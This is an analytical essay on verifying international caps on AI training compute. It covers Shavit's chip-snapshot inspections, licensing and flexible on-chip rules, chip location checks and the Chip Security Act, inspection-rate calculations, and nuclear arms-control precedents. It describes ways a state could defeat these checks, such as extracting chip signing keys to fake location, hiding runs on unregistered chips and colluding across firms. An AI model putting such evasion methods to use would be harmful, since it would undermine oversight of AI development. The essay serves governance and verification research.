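| It does not report the 4,000 chips' snapshots | An inspector draws one of the chips at random and reads the hashes |
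| It reports a false transcript for a smaller run | The rerun in the trusted cluster does not lead to the snapshot |
| It reports the run as ten short ones | Nine of them do not start from approved random weights |
| It uses 4,000 chips it has bought secretly | The directory shows that they left the factory and never reached a declared owner |
| It refuses the inspection | The refusal counts as a sign of guilt, as it would in a financial audit |

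The third of these checks is the weakest because it needs the proof-of-training transcript, which nobody has. The others use methods that exist in some form, though nobody has combined them on this scale.

In Shavit's examples, inspectors detect the run within 30 days after it ends, when the state already has its model. As the earlier example of two states showed, a cheater caught that late keeps most of what it gained. Shavit's remedy is to look for smaller runs. If inspectors sample continuously and treat runs of half or a quarter of the cap as suspicious, they can find a forbidden run while it is still going on. This requires more inspections and puts more lawful runs under suspicion.

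### What Shavit conceded

Shavit wrote that he was offering a high-level design and a list of open problems "rather than proposing a comprehensive shovel-ready solution". He said that if some of the problems proved unsolvable, somebody would have to change the design or promise less. Later advocates of a cap have not always been as careful to state these limits.

Shavit's most damaging concession is that he knew of no straightforward way for a chip to recognise when it is training a neural network and should save snapshots, because AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs. He also wanted to spare universities and small projects the cost of compliance. Until chips can recognise training, some of them have to run without the logging firmware, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. In the example above, exempting 5% of the state's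 chips would leave 5,000 unmonitored, more than the forbidden run needs. Shavit hoped that Verifiers could press Provers to include a larger share over time.

Chips already in use are another gap. Manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of them by 2023. Many lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. Shavit expected them to matter less as faster chips appeared, but that will happen only once the faster chips carry the firmware, and until then each year's sales add more unmonitored chips.

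The system deliberately excludes consumer graphics cards. They matter little for large runs mainly because they exchange data slowly, at 64 gigabytes per second for an RTX 4090 compared with 900 for an H100. Shavit cited early work on training over slow connections and admitted that such training might become good enough for somebody willing to accept the cost. Governments might then have to look for data centres, or regulate the high-capacity switches that link computers together.

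The system also misses small training runs, including further training of an existing large model, which he acknowledged could do substantial harm. Neither the system nor counting chips helps once copies of a forbidden model's weights are circulating. He thought policing small runs or circulating copies through the hardware would mean watching citizens' personal computers, which he found unacceptable.

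He worried most about supply-chain tampering when the Prover is a powerful state, because a chipmaker and its government could agree to build in a hidden way to switch off the logging. He proposed that manufacturers publish the designs of their chips' security components so that rivals could look for back doors, and noted that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to use one such open design. Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it, and he said a full solution was beyond the scope of his paper.

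Finally, a Prover can leave the system at any time. Shavit presented this as a virtue because it respects national sovereignty. His design only detects violations, so the chips keep working for a state that has announced it will train whatever it wants.

### Licences that expire and chips that connect only to their own group

Two American studies of January 2024 considered chips that would themselves refuse to do forbidden work. Both were mainly about export controls.

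CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would let the chip run only if the chip had current firmware and, where required, a valid operating licence. The licence would be a short digital message, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, that permits one named chip to run for a limited time or amount of computation. The module would check the signature. If the owner broke the terms of sale or refused a required check, the regulator would not renew the licence, and the chip would stop when its licence expired. Disconnecting the chip from the internet would not keep it running, because no shutdown command is needed.

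The module must keep an accurate count of what remains, and the owner must not be able to disable it. Engineers could spread many small licence checks across the chip, each controlling an essential operation such as addition or message passing. An attacker would then have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control.

CNAS also described a design in which a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, would record and sign facts about the chip's work, such as the amount of computation in a training run. The Verifier would not have to see the code. If this worked, it would replace Shavit's transcripts and reruns, but it relies more heavily on the hardware. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could sign false records, whereas a Prover in Shavit's system would still need a convincing history for the weights.

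Much of the technology already exists. Apple uses it to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS (2024) noted that NVIDIA's AI chips already carried secure cryptographic modules. But the makers of these products rarely design them to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* therefore distinguished owners who are minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. The covert ones resemble Shavit's Prover, who cheats only if he can still look innocent. Tamper-evident chips, on which an attack leaves marks for an inspector to find, may be enough to deter them, but the chip has to withstand the attack if its owner does not mind being caught.

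CNAS estimated that leading companies could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. If they had started when the study was published, that would have been between the middle of 2025 and the start of 2028. CNAS hoped that such chips would let governments think beyond slow institutions like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But CNAS said in the same study that governments would still have to track who owns the chips and, where required, inspect them for tampering, which are the slow parts of the Agency's work.

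In the same month RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, which considered features that might let the Commerce Department exempt some AI chips from its export controls. One was offline licensing, which resembles CNAS's operating licence. Another was the fixed set, a version of the networking limit described earlier. Each chip would recognise the others in its group and block fast connections to any chip outside it.

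The size of the set limits the size of a practical training run. By the same arithmetic as before, 256 H100s would need about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Few developers would wait that long, so the set works as a rough compute cap without anyone measuring a training run. But the seller has to choose the number when it sells the chips, and faster chips or better algorithms will make any choice too generous after a few years. A buyer can also link several sets through slower connections, though how much that helps depends on how well developers learn to train over them. Like a licence, a fixed set also depends on the chip's resistance to tampering.

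*Conditional export controls on AI chips*, a later policy proposal, combined fixed sets, slower connections and offline licensing, but cautioned that some mechanisms may take years of research to implement securely. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) was more optimistic. It described a minimal licensing system that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Existing chips with certain fairly common security features might support it within a year. CNAS had also suggested starting with firmware, as an extra precaution for exports to places where smuggling was likely.

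An export licence lets the government that issues it turn off the other side's computers, a power that could hardly survive in a treaty between rivals. Washington may like to have this power over chips in China, but Beijing has no comparable power over chips in the United States, and it would be strange for either to accept the arrangement as a form of mutual verification. Sharing the signing keys would help, but each side could then stop the other's machines by withholding its signature.

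### Chips that carry a changeable set of rules

The designers of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, wanted chips that could support an agreement between states. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) proposed putting a second processor beside the AI chip to check each computation against a set of rules. A rule might limit the type and size of computation, or require a licence. The memo required that even a sophisticated attacker with physical access have no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently destroying the device. It also required that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

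A month later Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, developed the proposal with international governance as its main purpose. Two of the four worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative technology. The group had good reason to want flexibility, because nobody in 2024 could say what an AI treaty of 2030 ought to forbid, and chips take years to design and replace. If the rules are software, governments can install the hardware first and negotiate the limits later.

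The third part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguished between agreements based on verification and those based on a ruleset. In the first kind, the chips help states check on each other, and governments decide how to respond. In the second, the chips apply the agreed rules directly. A ruleset would prevent a state from openly breaking the cap, because its chips would not run the forbidden job. But any flaw in the hardware would do far more harm, since states might stop watching for violations they believed impossible.

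The memo's first condition is very demanding. CNAS described tamper-proofing as the last stage of a long programme and tamper-evidence as the more feasible step. A flexHEG would make inspections unnecessary only if its tamper-proofing held against the best-equipped governments in the world, which would own the chips and have years to work on them. The flexibility also creates a risk, because whoever can change the rules can abuse them. An agreement would have to specify how many signatures a change needs and what happens if one government stops signing.

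These designs are still at the research and prototype stage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covered location checks, offline licensing and verifiable reports about training, and drew on a workshop of specialists to list the open questions about each. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million, a modest sum for a device that has to defeat national intelligence services. The round was for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them, and it named compliance with international AI agreements as one of the purposes.

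### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification, the narrowest of these mechanisms, checks only where a chip is, and it has come closest to general use. It has advanced because American politicians want to stop smugglers from taking chips to China, a more immediate concern to most of them than a treaty.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual way to verify a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a signature that only that chip can produce, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, and light takes about 17 milliseconds to make the round trip, so a chip that sends a valid reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds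 cannot be in Shenzhen. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

This argument depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer the signals while the chip worked in China. Researchers had already demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100s, according to Transformer. Real networks add delays of their own, which limits the accuracy to about 20 miles at best, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from another in the same city.

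NVIDIA introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, primarily as a tool for managing data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program that customers install on their servers and that sends data about the chips to a service NVIDIA runs. Chips from the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also cryptographically attest that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration.

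Using the software was voluntary at first. In November 2026 NVIDIA made it a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November NVIDIA said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The announcement came a day before the first of a series of congressional hearings on chip smuggling at which NVIDIA's chief executive was to appear. NVIDIA gave no starting date for the requirement, but said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, about as many as five of the 20,000-chip clusters described earlier.

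Fleet Intelligence resembles a small part of Shavit's third stage. It can help keep a directory of chips up to date after sale, but the customer installs it, so an owner with something to hide can choose not to. It also does not show who is using a chip or for what. TecnoAndroid points out that a company can rent chips abroad without importing any. The US Commerce Department has tried to address this with separate rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

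Congress has been moving to require some form of chip tracking. Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42–0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a release from the House committee on China, said that the Commerce Department would have to implement location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the bill did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, accepted some of their existing security practices instead, and let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules.

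By November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures a chance of up to 65%. The same day, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the Act in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. At that point the Act was likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

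The version Eastland describes would require the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced AI chips either track where the chips are or monitor inventories of them. The choice may matter, because a chip that answers a timed signal gives evidence its owner cannot easily fake, whereas an inventory may be little more than the owner's own list. The industry had earlier argued that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible, so companies may well prefer the list. The requirement also covers only chips that go abroad, so the Chinese government would learn nothing from it about what American companies were training at home.

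## Calculations of how many chips and inspectors a limit would need

Inspectors could not examine every AI chip in a large country, but random inspections need to find only one chip that holds a snapshot from a forbidden training run. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample to find one, and Baker separately estimated what the inspections would cost. Both thought the burden would be comparable to that of nuclear inspections.

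### The chance that one chip gives the run away

Suppose a Prover owns *C* chips that can each perform *a* operations a day, and spends *T* days on a forbidden training run of *H* operations. At full speed the run needs *H*/(*aT*) chips, so a chip picked at random belongs to it with probability *H*/(*aTC*).

The chip must also hold a snapshot. The firmware takes snapshots at random moments, on average *f* times a day, so the chance that a chip takes at least one in the *m* days between rounds of inspection is 1 − e⁻ᶠᵐ. Counting only *m* days is cautious, since from the second round on a chip has usually been at work for longer than that.

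Multiplying the two chances gives the probability *q* that one inspection exposes the run:

*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e⁻ᶠᵐ)

All of *n* inspections miss with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If the Verifier wants to catch the run with probability *p*, this must be no more than 1 − *p*, which requires

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

There are *T*/*m* rounds during the run, so the number of chips to inspect in each round is *s* = *n* × *m*/*T*.

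Shavit's example is Chinchilla-280B, a projected model with four times as many weights as the real Chinchilla.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Forbidden operations | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| *a* | Operations per chip per day (H100) | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| *C* | Chips the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| *T* | Days the forbidden operations take | 365 |
| *m* | Days between rounds | 30 |
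| *f* | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| *p* | Desired chance of detection | 0.9 |

The run needs 314 chips, or 0.314% of the stock. A chip has a 95% chance of taking a snapshot within 30 days, so *q* is about 0.298%. Dividing ln 0.1 by ln(1 − 0.00298) gives about 770 inspections a year, or 63 a month. The Verifier therefore has a 90% chance of catching the run after looking at fewer than one chip in a hundred. (The caption of Shavit's table attaches the 30 days to *T*, but his figures come out only if 30 days is the interval between rounds and the run lasts a year.)

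Shavit assumed that every chip works at full speed, which favours the cheater. At the 40% efficiency used earlier, the run would occupy 785 chips and the Verifier would need only about 310 inspections. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of inspections.

### Why the guarantee starts at twice the threshold

Only snapshots taken after a run passes the threshold are incriminating, so a run that goes slightly past it leaves hardly any. Shavit therefore promised to detect only runs of at least 2*H*, and the *H* in his formula is the second half of such a run. The run in the example uses 19.8 × 10²⁴ operations in total.

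The same 770 inspections could also catch smaller violations. The formula implies a chance of about 21% of catching a training run that exceeds the threshold by a tenth, 68% for one that exceeds it by half, and 99% for one that reaches three times the threshold.

Shavit gave two reasons not to worry much about the gap. First, the Verifier can halve *H* to restore the guarantee at the original figure, although this doubles the inspections. Second, a model trained with less than twice the permitted compute may be only slightly better than a legal one. The second reason is sound if the parties chose the cap with some safety margin, but much weaker if they set it just below a level they believed to be dangerous.

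### Run size, chip stock and chip speed

When the run uses a small share of the chips, the formula simplifies. With Shavit's values for *p*, *f* and *m*, the number of inspections per year is roughly

2.4 × (operations all the chips could perform in a year) / *H*

The number rises in proportion to the chip stock and falls in proportion to the size of the run, as Shavit's own results show:

| Model | *H* | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 owned | 10 million owned |
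|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

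Faster chips also require more inspections. If each chip does three times as much work, a third as many chips can complete the same run, and the Verifier is less likely to select one of them. If the Prover in the example had owned 100,000 chips three times as fast as the H100, 105 of them could have completed the run, and the Verifier would have needed about 2,300 inspections. Better algorithms have the same effect, because halving the cap to allow for them doubles the number of inspections.

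The simplified formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so a Prover gains little by training more slowly. A slower run uses fewer chips, which makes each inspection less likely to check one of them, but it also lasts through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculated that stretching a run up to a hundredfold reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%.

, Finishing faster by spreading the work over more chips would not help a Prover either. Even if most chips finished before taking a snapshot, the total number of snapshots would stay the same, and they would end up on more chips. If the state in the example performed its forbidden operations in three days on 38,000 chips, one ordinary round of 63 inspections afterwards would have a 99.9% chance of catching it.

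### A global inspectorate

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch a run of this size anywhere in the world. To allow for several years of growth, he assumed there would be 10 million chips, more than five times the stock of 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. With the same monthly rounds and 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

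His only support for the figure of 1,000 chips was a suggestion that inspectors could work faster if the chips came to a central site. The figure amounts to four or five chips per working day. Checking a chip's serial number and reading its stored hashes might take minutes, but checking whether a government's engineers had physically tampered with it could take much longer.

Nuclear inspections offer a rough comparison. Baker reported that the Agency verified 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, and he estimated that its inspectors examined another 140,000 items, assuming that they took stock at 80% of 700 facilities and examined 250 items at each. With 280 inspectors, that is about 590 seals and items per inspector. At that pace Shavit's programme would need around 390 inspectors, and if each chip took a full working day it would need over 1,000. Shavit's assumption looks optimistic, but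 even the last figure is less than four times the Agency's inspectorate, a small commitment for governments that fear what a forbidden model could do.

Most of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, according to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates chip sales. An inspector could save time by checking a whole rack in one visit, but the formula assumes that inspectors pick each chip independently. Chips in one rack have probably worked on the same job, so checking all 72 may reveal little more than checking one. To keep the promised 90%, inspectors would have to visit many racks and examine a few chips in each.

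### What inspections would cost

Baker compared the burden of checking chips with that of existing nuclear safeguards. He used a simpler version of Shavit's formula, without the snapshot term, and assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips running for a year. He set the world stock at 2.5 billion chips, deliberately far above any foreseeable number. Inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the smaller violation, and 58,000 for the larger. Even the higher number is only about three and a half times the Agency's combined load of seals and other items, and a world with that many chips would be much richer.

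He then estimated the output lost while facilities stand idle:

- **Nuclear safeguards:** Nuclear electricity makes up 0.4% of world product. If the average plant loses two days a year to inspections, the loss is 0.4% × 2/365, or 0.002% of world product.
- **AI chips:** Inspectors examine 0.023% of the chips each year, and each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day. If AI chips produced the entire world's output, the loss would be 0.023% × 100/365, or 0.006%.

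The guess of 100 idle chips remains reasonable, since a Blackwell rack holds 72. The assumption about the chips' output is deliberately far too high. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly 1% of world product. If the chips' output is also roughly 1% of world product, the loss falls to about 0.00006%, far below the nuclear figure.

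Baker's calculation is more sensitive to how he defines a serious violation. He supported his lower figure, 10,000 chips for a year, by citing PaLM, a Google language model that used 6,000 chips for two months. That equals 1,000 chips for a year, a tenth of his figure. To catch a run of PaLM's size, inspectors would have to examine ten times as many chips, or 5.8 million a year from the enormous stock he assumed. The interruptions would still cost little on the more realistic view of output, but the inspectorate would not be small. Baker also left out any interruption to chip factories, which he said could make the costs much higher, and he warned against treating his rough figures as robust predictions.

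### The calculation with the chips of 2025 and 2026

The figures that follow come from applying Shavit's formula to Epoch AI's estimate of the world's chips. Neither Shavit nor Epoch AI has published them.

Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. The total had tripled in a year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, to about 60 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100s by comparing their peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic. Shavit used 16-bit speeds, but the difference in precision usually changes the ratio between chips very little.

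The formula depends on total computing power, so it does not matter how many physical chips provide it. Inspectors would only have to draw faster chips more often, in proportion to their speed, or a cheater would simply use the fastest ones. With Shavit's other assumptions unchanged, the results are:

| *H* | Inspections a year, stock at the end of 2025 | Inspections a year, stock expected at the end of 2026 |
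|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | 4.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 153,000 | 459,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 15,000 | 46,000 |

At 1,000 chips per inspector, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have needed about 150 inspectors at the end of 2025 and would need about 460 at the end of 2026. If the stock of chips keeps tripling each year, it would need almost 1,400 at the end of 2027. Shavit's imagined stock of 10 million faster chips is equivalent to 30 million H100s, a level the world probably passed in the first half of 2026. His estimate has therefore held up for three years, but it will not hold for much longer if the stock keeps growing at that pace.

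These figures are uncertain because the chip counts are. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips span roughly a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a March revision that cut the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. If the total for 2025 were 50% lower or higher, a threshold of 10²⁵ would need roughly 80 or 230 inspectors. The assumption that chips train at full speed matters more, since at 40% efficiency every number in the table would fall by 60%.

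The number of inspections grows because the threshold stays fixed while the chip stock expands. The largest runs of the day stay easy to find however many chips there are. Finding a run that uses 1% of the world's computing power for a year takes about 240 inspections worldwide, whether that 1% is 200,000 H100s or 2 million. But a cap meant to keep a particular capability out of reach cannot rise with the chip stock, so enforcing it takes more inspections as chips are added.

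### What the formula leaves out

*C* counts only registered chips, so the inspections cannot reveal a run on chips missing from the directory. About 1,600 H100s at 40% efficiency could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, and those chips would make up only one part in 12,500 of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. The directory would therefore have to be accurate to better than 0.01%, which I think is far harder than hiring a few hundred inspectors. Shavit acknowledged that runs small enough to fit on unmonitored chips could escape detection.

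Exemptions for universities and small projects weaken a limit in the same way, but openly. If governments exempted 1% of the stock of chips at the end of 2025, the exempt chips would have the computing power of 200,000 H100s. Anyone who could combine them could perform 10²⁵ operations in a day and a half. Shavit suggested restricting the connections between exempt chips, but left open how an inspector could later verify those connections.

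Firms can also collude. Suppose ten companies each own 100,000 H100s and each contributes 31 or 32 chips to the run in Shavit's example. A Verifier who audits one of them with 770 inspections has only about a 21% chance of detecting the run. Auditing all ten at the same rate restores the 90% chance, which is why Shavit proposed treating every owner as part of one large Prover. He thought this mattered most between states, since a government could force several of its companies to take part. Inspectors also could not safely concentrate on the biggest owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves the equivalent of nearly 6 million H100s with everyone else.

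Finally, Shavit's formula does not account for false accusations, although his definition of a good test allows a small chance that a true training transcript fails. If one honest transcript in a thousand failed and inspectors tested one snapshot per chip, 153,000 inspections would produce about 150 false alarms a year. Repeating the test could clear up those caused by hardware noise, but it would not help an owner who had lost the records. Shavit's scheme requires owners to keep transcripts even for small runs, because a snapshot without one could have come from a run of any size. Inspectors therefore could not tell a research group that had deleted an old experiment from one that was cheating.

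The parties would be tempted to excuse a few unexplained snapshots. At Shavit's sampling rate, excusing two unexplained chips a year would cut the chance of catching the forbidden run from 90% to about 40%, because his 770 inspections would on average find 2.3 chips holding evidence of it.

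## Historical evidence from nuclear arms control

The calculations above assume that a state will admit inspectors and that someone will notice any chips it fails to declare. The calculations can't show whether governments would behave this way, so Baker studied the history of nuclear weapons agreements. States have checked on one another under more than a dozen of these agreements over more than fifty years, and have far more practice with nuclear weapons than with any other weapon.

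He worked from public sources. He took the methods mainly from a nonproliferation textbook and the treaty texts, and the record of successes and failures from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. For the politics he used histories of the negotiations and the writings of Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START with Russia for the United States. Intelligence agencies publish little about how they find secret weapons programmes, so the history is thinnest on hidden violations, the kind a chip directory is most likely to miss.

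### Three families of treaties

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. They must also accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of inspections and accounts for nuclear material. Ordinary safeguards work much like a financial audit. Each state declares its facilities and the uranium and plutonium in them, and inspectors count containers, weigh some of them and take samples. They put seals and cameras on stored material to avoid measuring it again at every visit. For the most sensitive material, the Agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting that enough for a bomb is missing, so the 90% in Shavit's and Baker's calculations has a precedent.

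Ordinary safeguards cover what a state has declared, while an Additional Protocol, which each state adopts separately, lets inspectors look for what the state has left out. The state must report more, including its uranium mines and workshops for making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, can swab surfaces almost anywhere else in the country for particles of nuclear material. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear states had adopted a Protocol by the time Baker wrote.

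The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made bilateral agreements to limit missiles, bombers and warheads. The Soviet Union feared spying and refused inspections, so the two governments verified the first agreements, in 1972, with their own satellites, radar and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, allowed on-site inspections. Under that treaty and the later START I and New START, which covered long-range weapons, each side listed its missiles and where it kept them. The other side could make between 10 and 28 inspections a year, depending on the treaty, to check the lists.

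Nuclear inspectors mostly counted things and used tape measures, but some of their methods show how to confirm one fact without learning others. In New START inspections, the host opened the front of a missile and laid a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a harder case. The SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. But their warheads differed, and experts built a detector that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons the warheads gave off.

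The remaining agreements ban nuclear tests. States verify these bans from a distance, now mainly with a network of about 300 stations that detect radioactive particles and the waves an explosion sends through the ground, the sea and the air. The network is already working, although its treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, has never entered into force.

### What the checks caught and missed

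Baker found that the strongest widely used system in each family had no known major failure. The weaker systems did worse.

| Strongest system | What tested it | Result | Weaker systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards with an Additional Protocol | Iran's undeclared nuclear activities | Inspectors found traces of uranium at three sites | Ordinary safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
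| Data exchanges and inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START | A Russian missile that broke the INF Treaty | The United States detected it | Washington and Moscow accused each other of lesser violations, which are hard to judge |
| Network of sensors for nuclear tests | Six North Korean tests | It detected all six | Experts still disagree about a possible test in 1979 |

Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia, but none acquired one as a member. North Korea left the treaty several years before it had a bomb. Baker also found no case of a state taking a significant quantity of material from a facility under safeguards. States that wanted a bomb usually built secret facilities instead.

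This is encouraging for declared chips, because it suggests that regular inspections can deter cheating at declared sites. But a government that wanted to break a compute cap would then have good reason to use chips missing from the directory, and Shavit's formula doesn't include those chips.

Inspectors rarely found the secret sites by themselves. By Baker's count, the Agency has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries, and in three of them (Iran, North Korea and Syria) it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council that Iraq had to accept after its defeat in the Gulf War. The usual account of the Iranian case is that an opposition group exposed the country's enrichment sites in 2002, though Baker was persuaded by analysts who argue that American intelligence had told the Agency first. *Toward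 a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is therefore too generous in crediting the Agency's monitoring system with uncovering those sites. An inspectorate for chips would probably depend on tips in the same way, and therefore on the few governments with good satellites and spies.

The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty about five years after Russia had begun to develop the forbidden missile. Baker tentatively judged that this was soon enough, because five years after the accusation Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth as many intermediate-range missiles as the Soviet Union once had. A forbidden training run takes months, and its owner can copy the finished model immediately, so a five-year delay would make detection almost worthless.

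The Agency can also be slow to reach a conclusion. For 2021 it reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with Additional Protocols had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The figure for 2019 was 62 of 131, so the pandemic does not explain the delay. The Agency is not accusing these states of violations, but a government deciding whether to keep obeying a compute cap would need an answer much sooner.

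A perfect detection record is weak evidence if few states have tried to cheat. Iran, which denies seeking a bomb, is the only state known to have pursued one under an Additional Protocol. A system that caught half of all violations would have had an even chance of catching that one case. The sensor network's record is better evidence because a network that detected 60% of explosions would have had less than a 5% chance of catching all six of North Korea's. But North Korea announced its tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that a state could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal.

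Some violations may have stayed secret. Baker thought there were probably few of these, partly because a state that builds a bomb to deter others usually wants them to know about it. That reason doesn't apply to AI, because a government could use a secretly trained model for espionage or weapons research without telling anybody.

### Why the early safeguards ignored secret sites

Baker collected four explanations from experts for the gap in the safeguards of the early 1970s. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them. They thought most states could not build everything they needed for a bomb without outside help. They considered it politically impossible to let inspectors search wherever they liked, and they knew of no good way for the Agency to find a hidden plant. Baker noted that the experts gave little evidence for these explanations. If the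 experts are right, the negotiators were wrong about the intelligence agencies from the start, and their other assumptions stopped being true within a couple of decades.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons and had done some of the work in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, later compared what Iraq meant for safeguards to what Chernobyl meant for nuclear safety.

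The Agency first used its existing powers to begin taking environmental samples and demanding the designs of new facilities earlier. Going further required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state had to ratify. That took years longer, and many states had still not adopted it when Baker wrote.

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency did not have even a model agreement for ordinary inspections until thirteen years after its founding. The model for the Additional Protocol followed in 1997, forty years after the founding. Supporters of a compute cap do not think they have that long. They also assume, for instance, that nobody can build a chip factory in secret or train a leading model without a huge cluster, and these assumptions could become outdated, as those of the nuclear negotiators did.

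### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Baker limited his argument to rules on training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and assumed that inspectors would use on-chip mechanisms such as Shavit's. He focused on the issues from nuclear negotiations that he expected to matter most for AI: the protection of secrets, the direct costs, and the lack of precedents and legal powers. He considered a difficulty manageable if states had adopted and successfully run a nuclear verification system that faced one at least as great.

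Data centres can be sensitive, but states have disclosed the locations of other sensitive sites. Nearly all have told the Agency where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers told each other where they kept their missiles. States have also let inspectors stand close to centrifuges and warheads whose designs were secret. Baker concluded that governments could accept foreigners near their AI chips if the inspections did not reveal data or software. He compared the costs of these inspections with those of nuclear inspections in the calculations described earlier.

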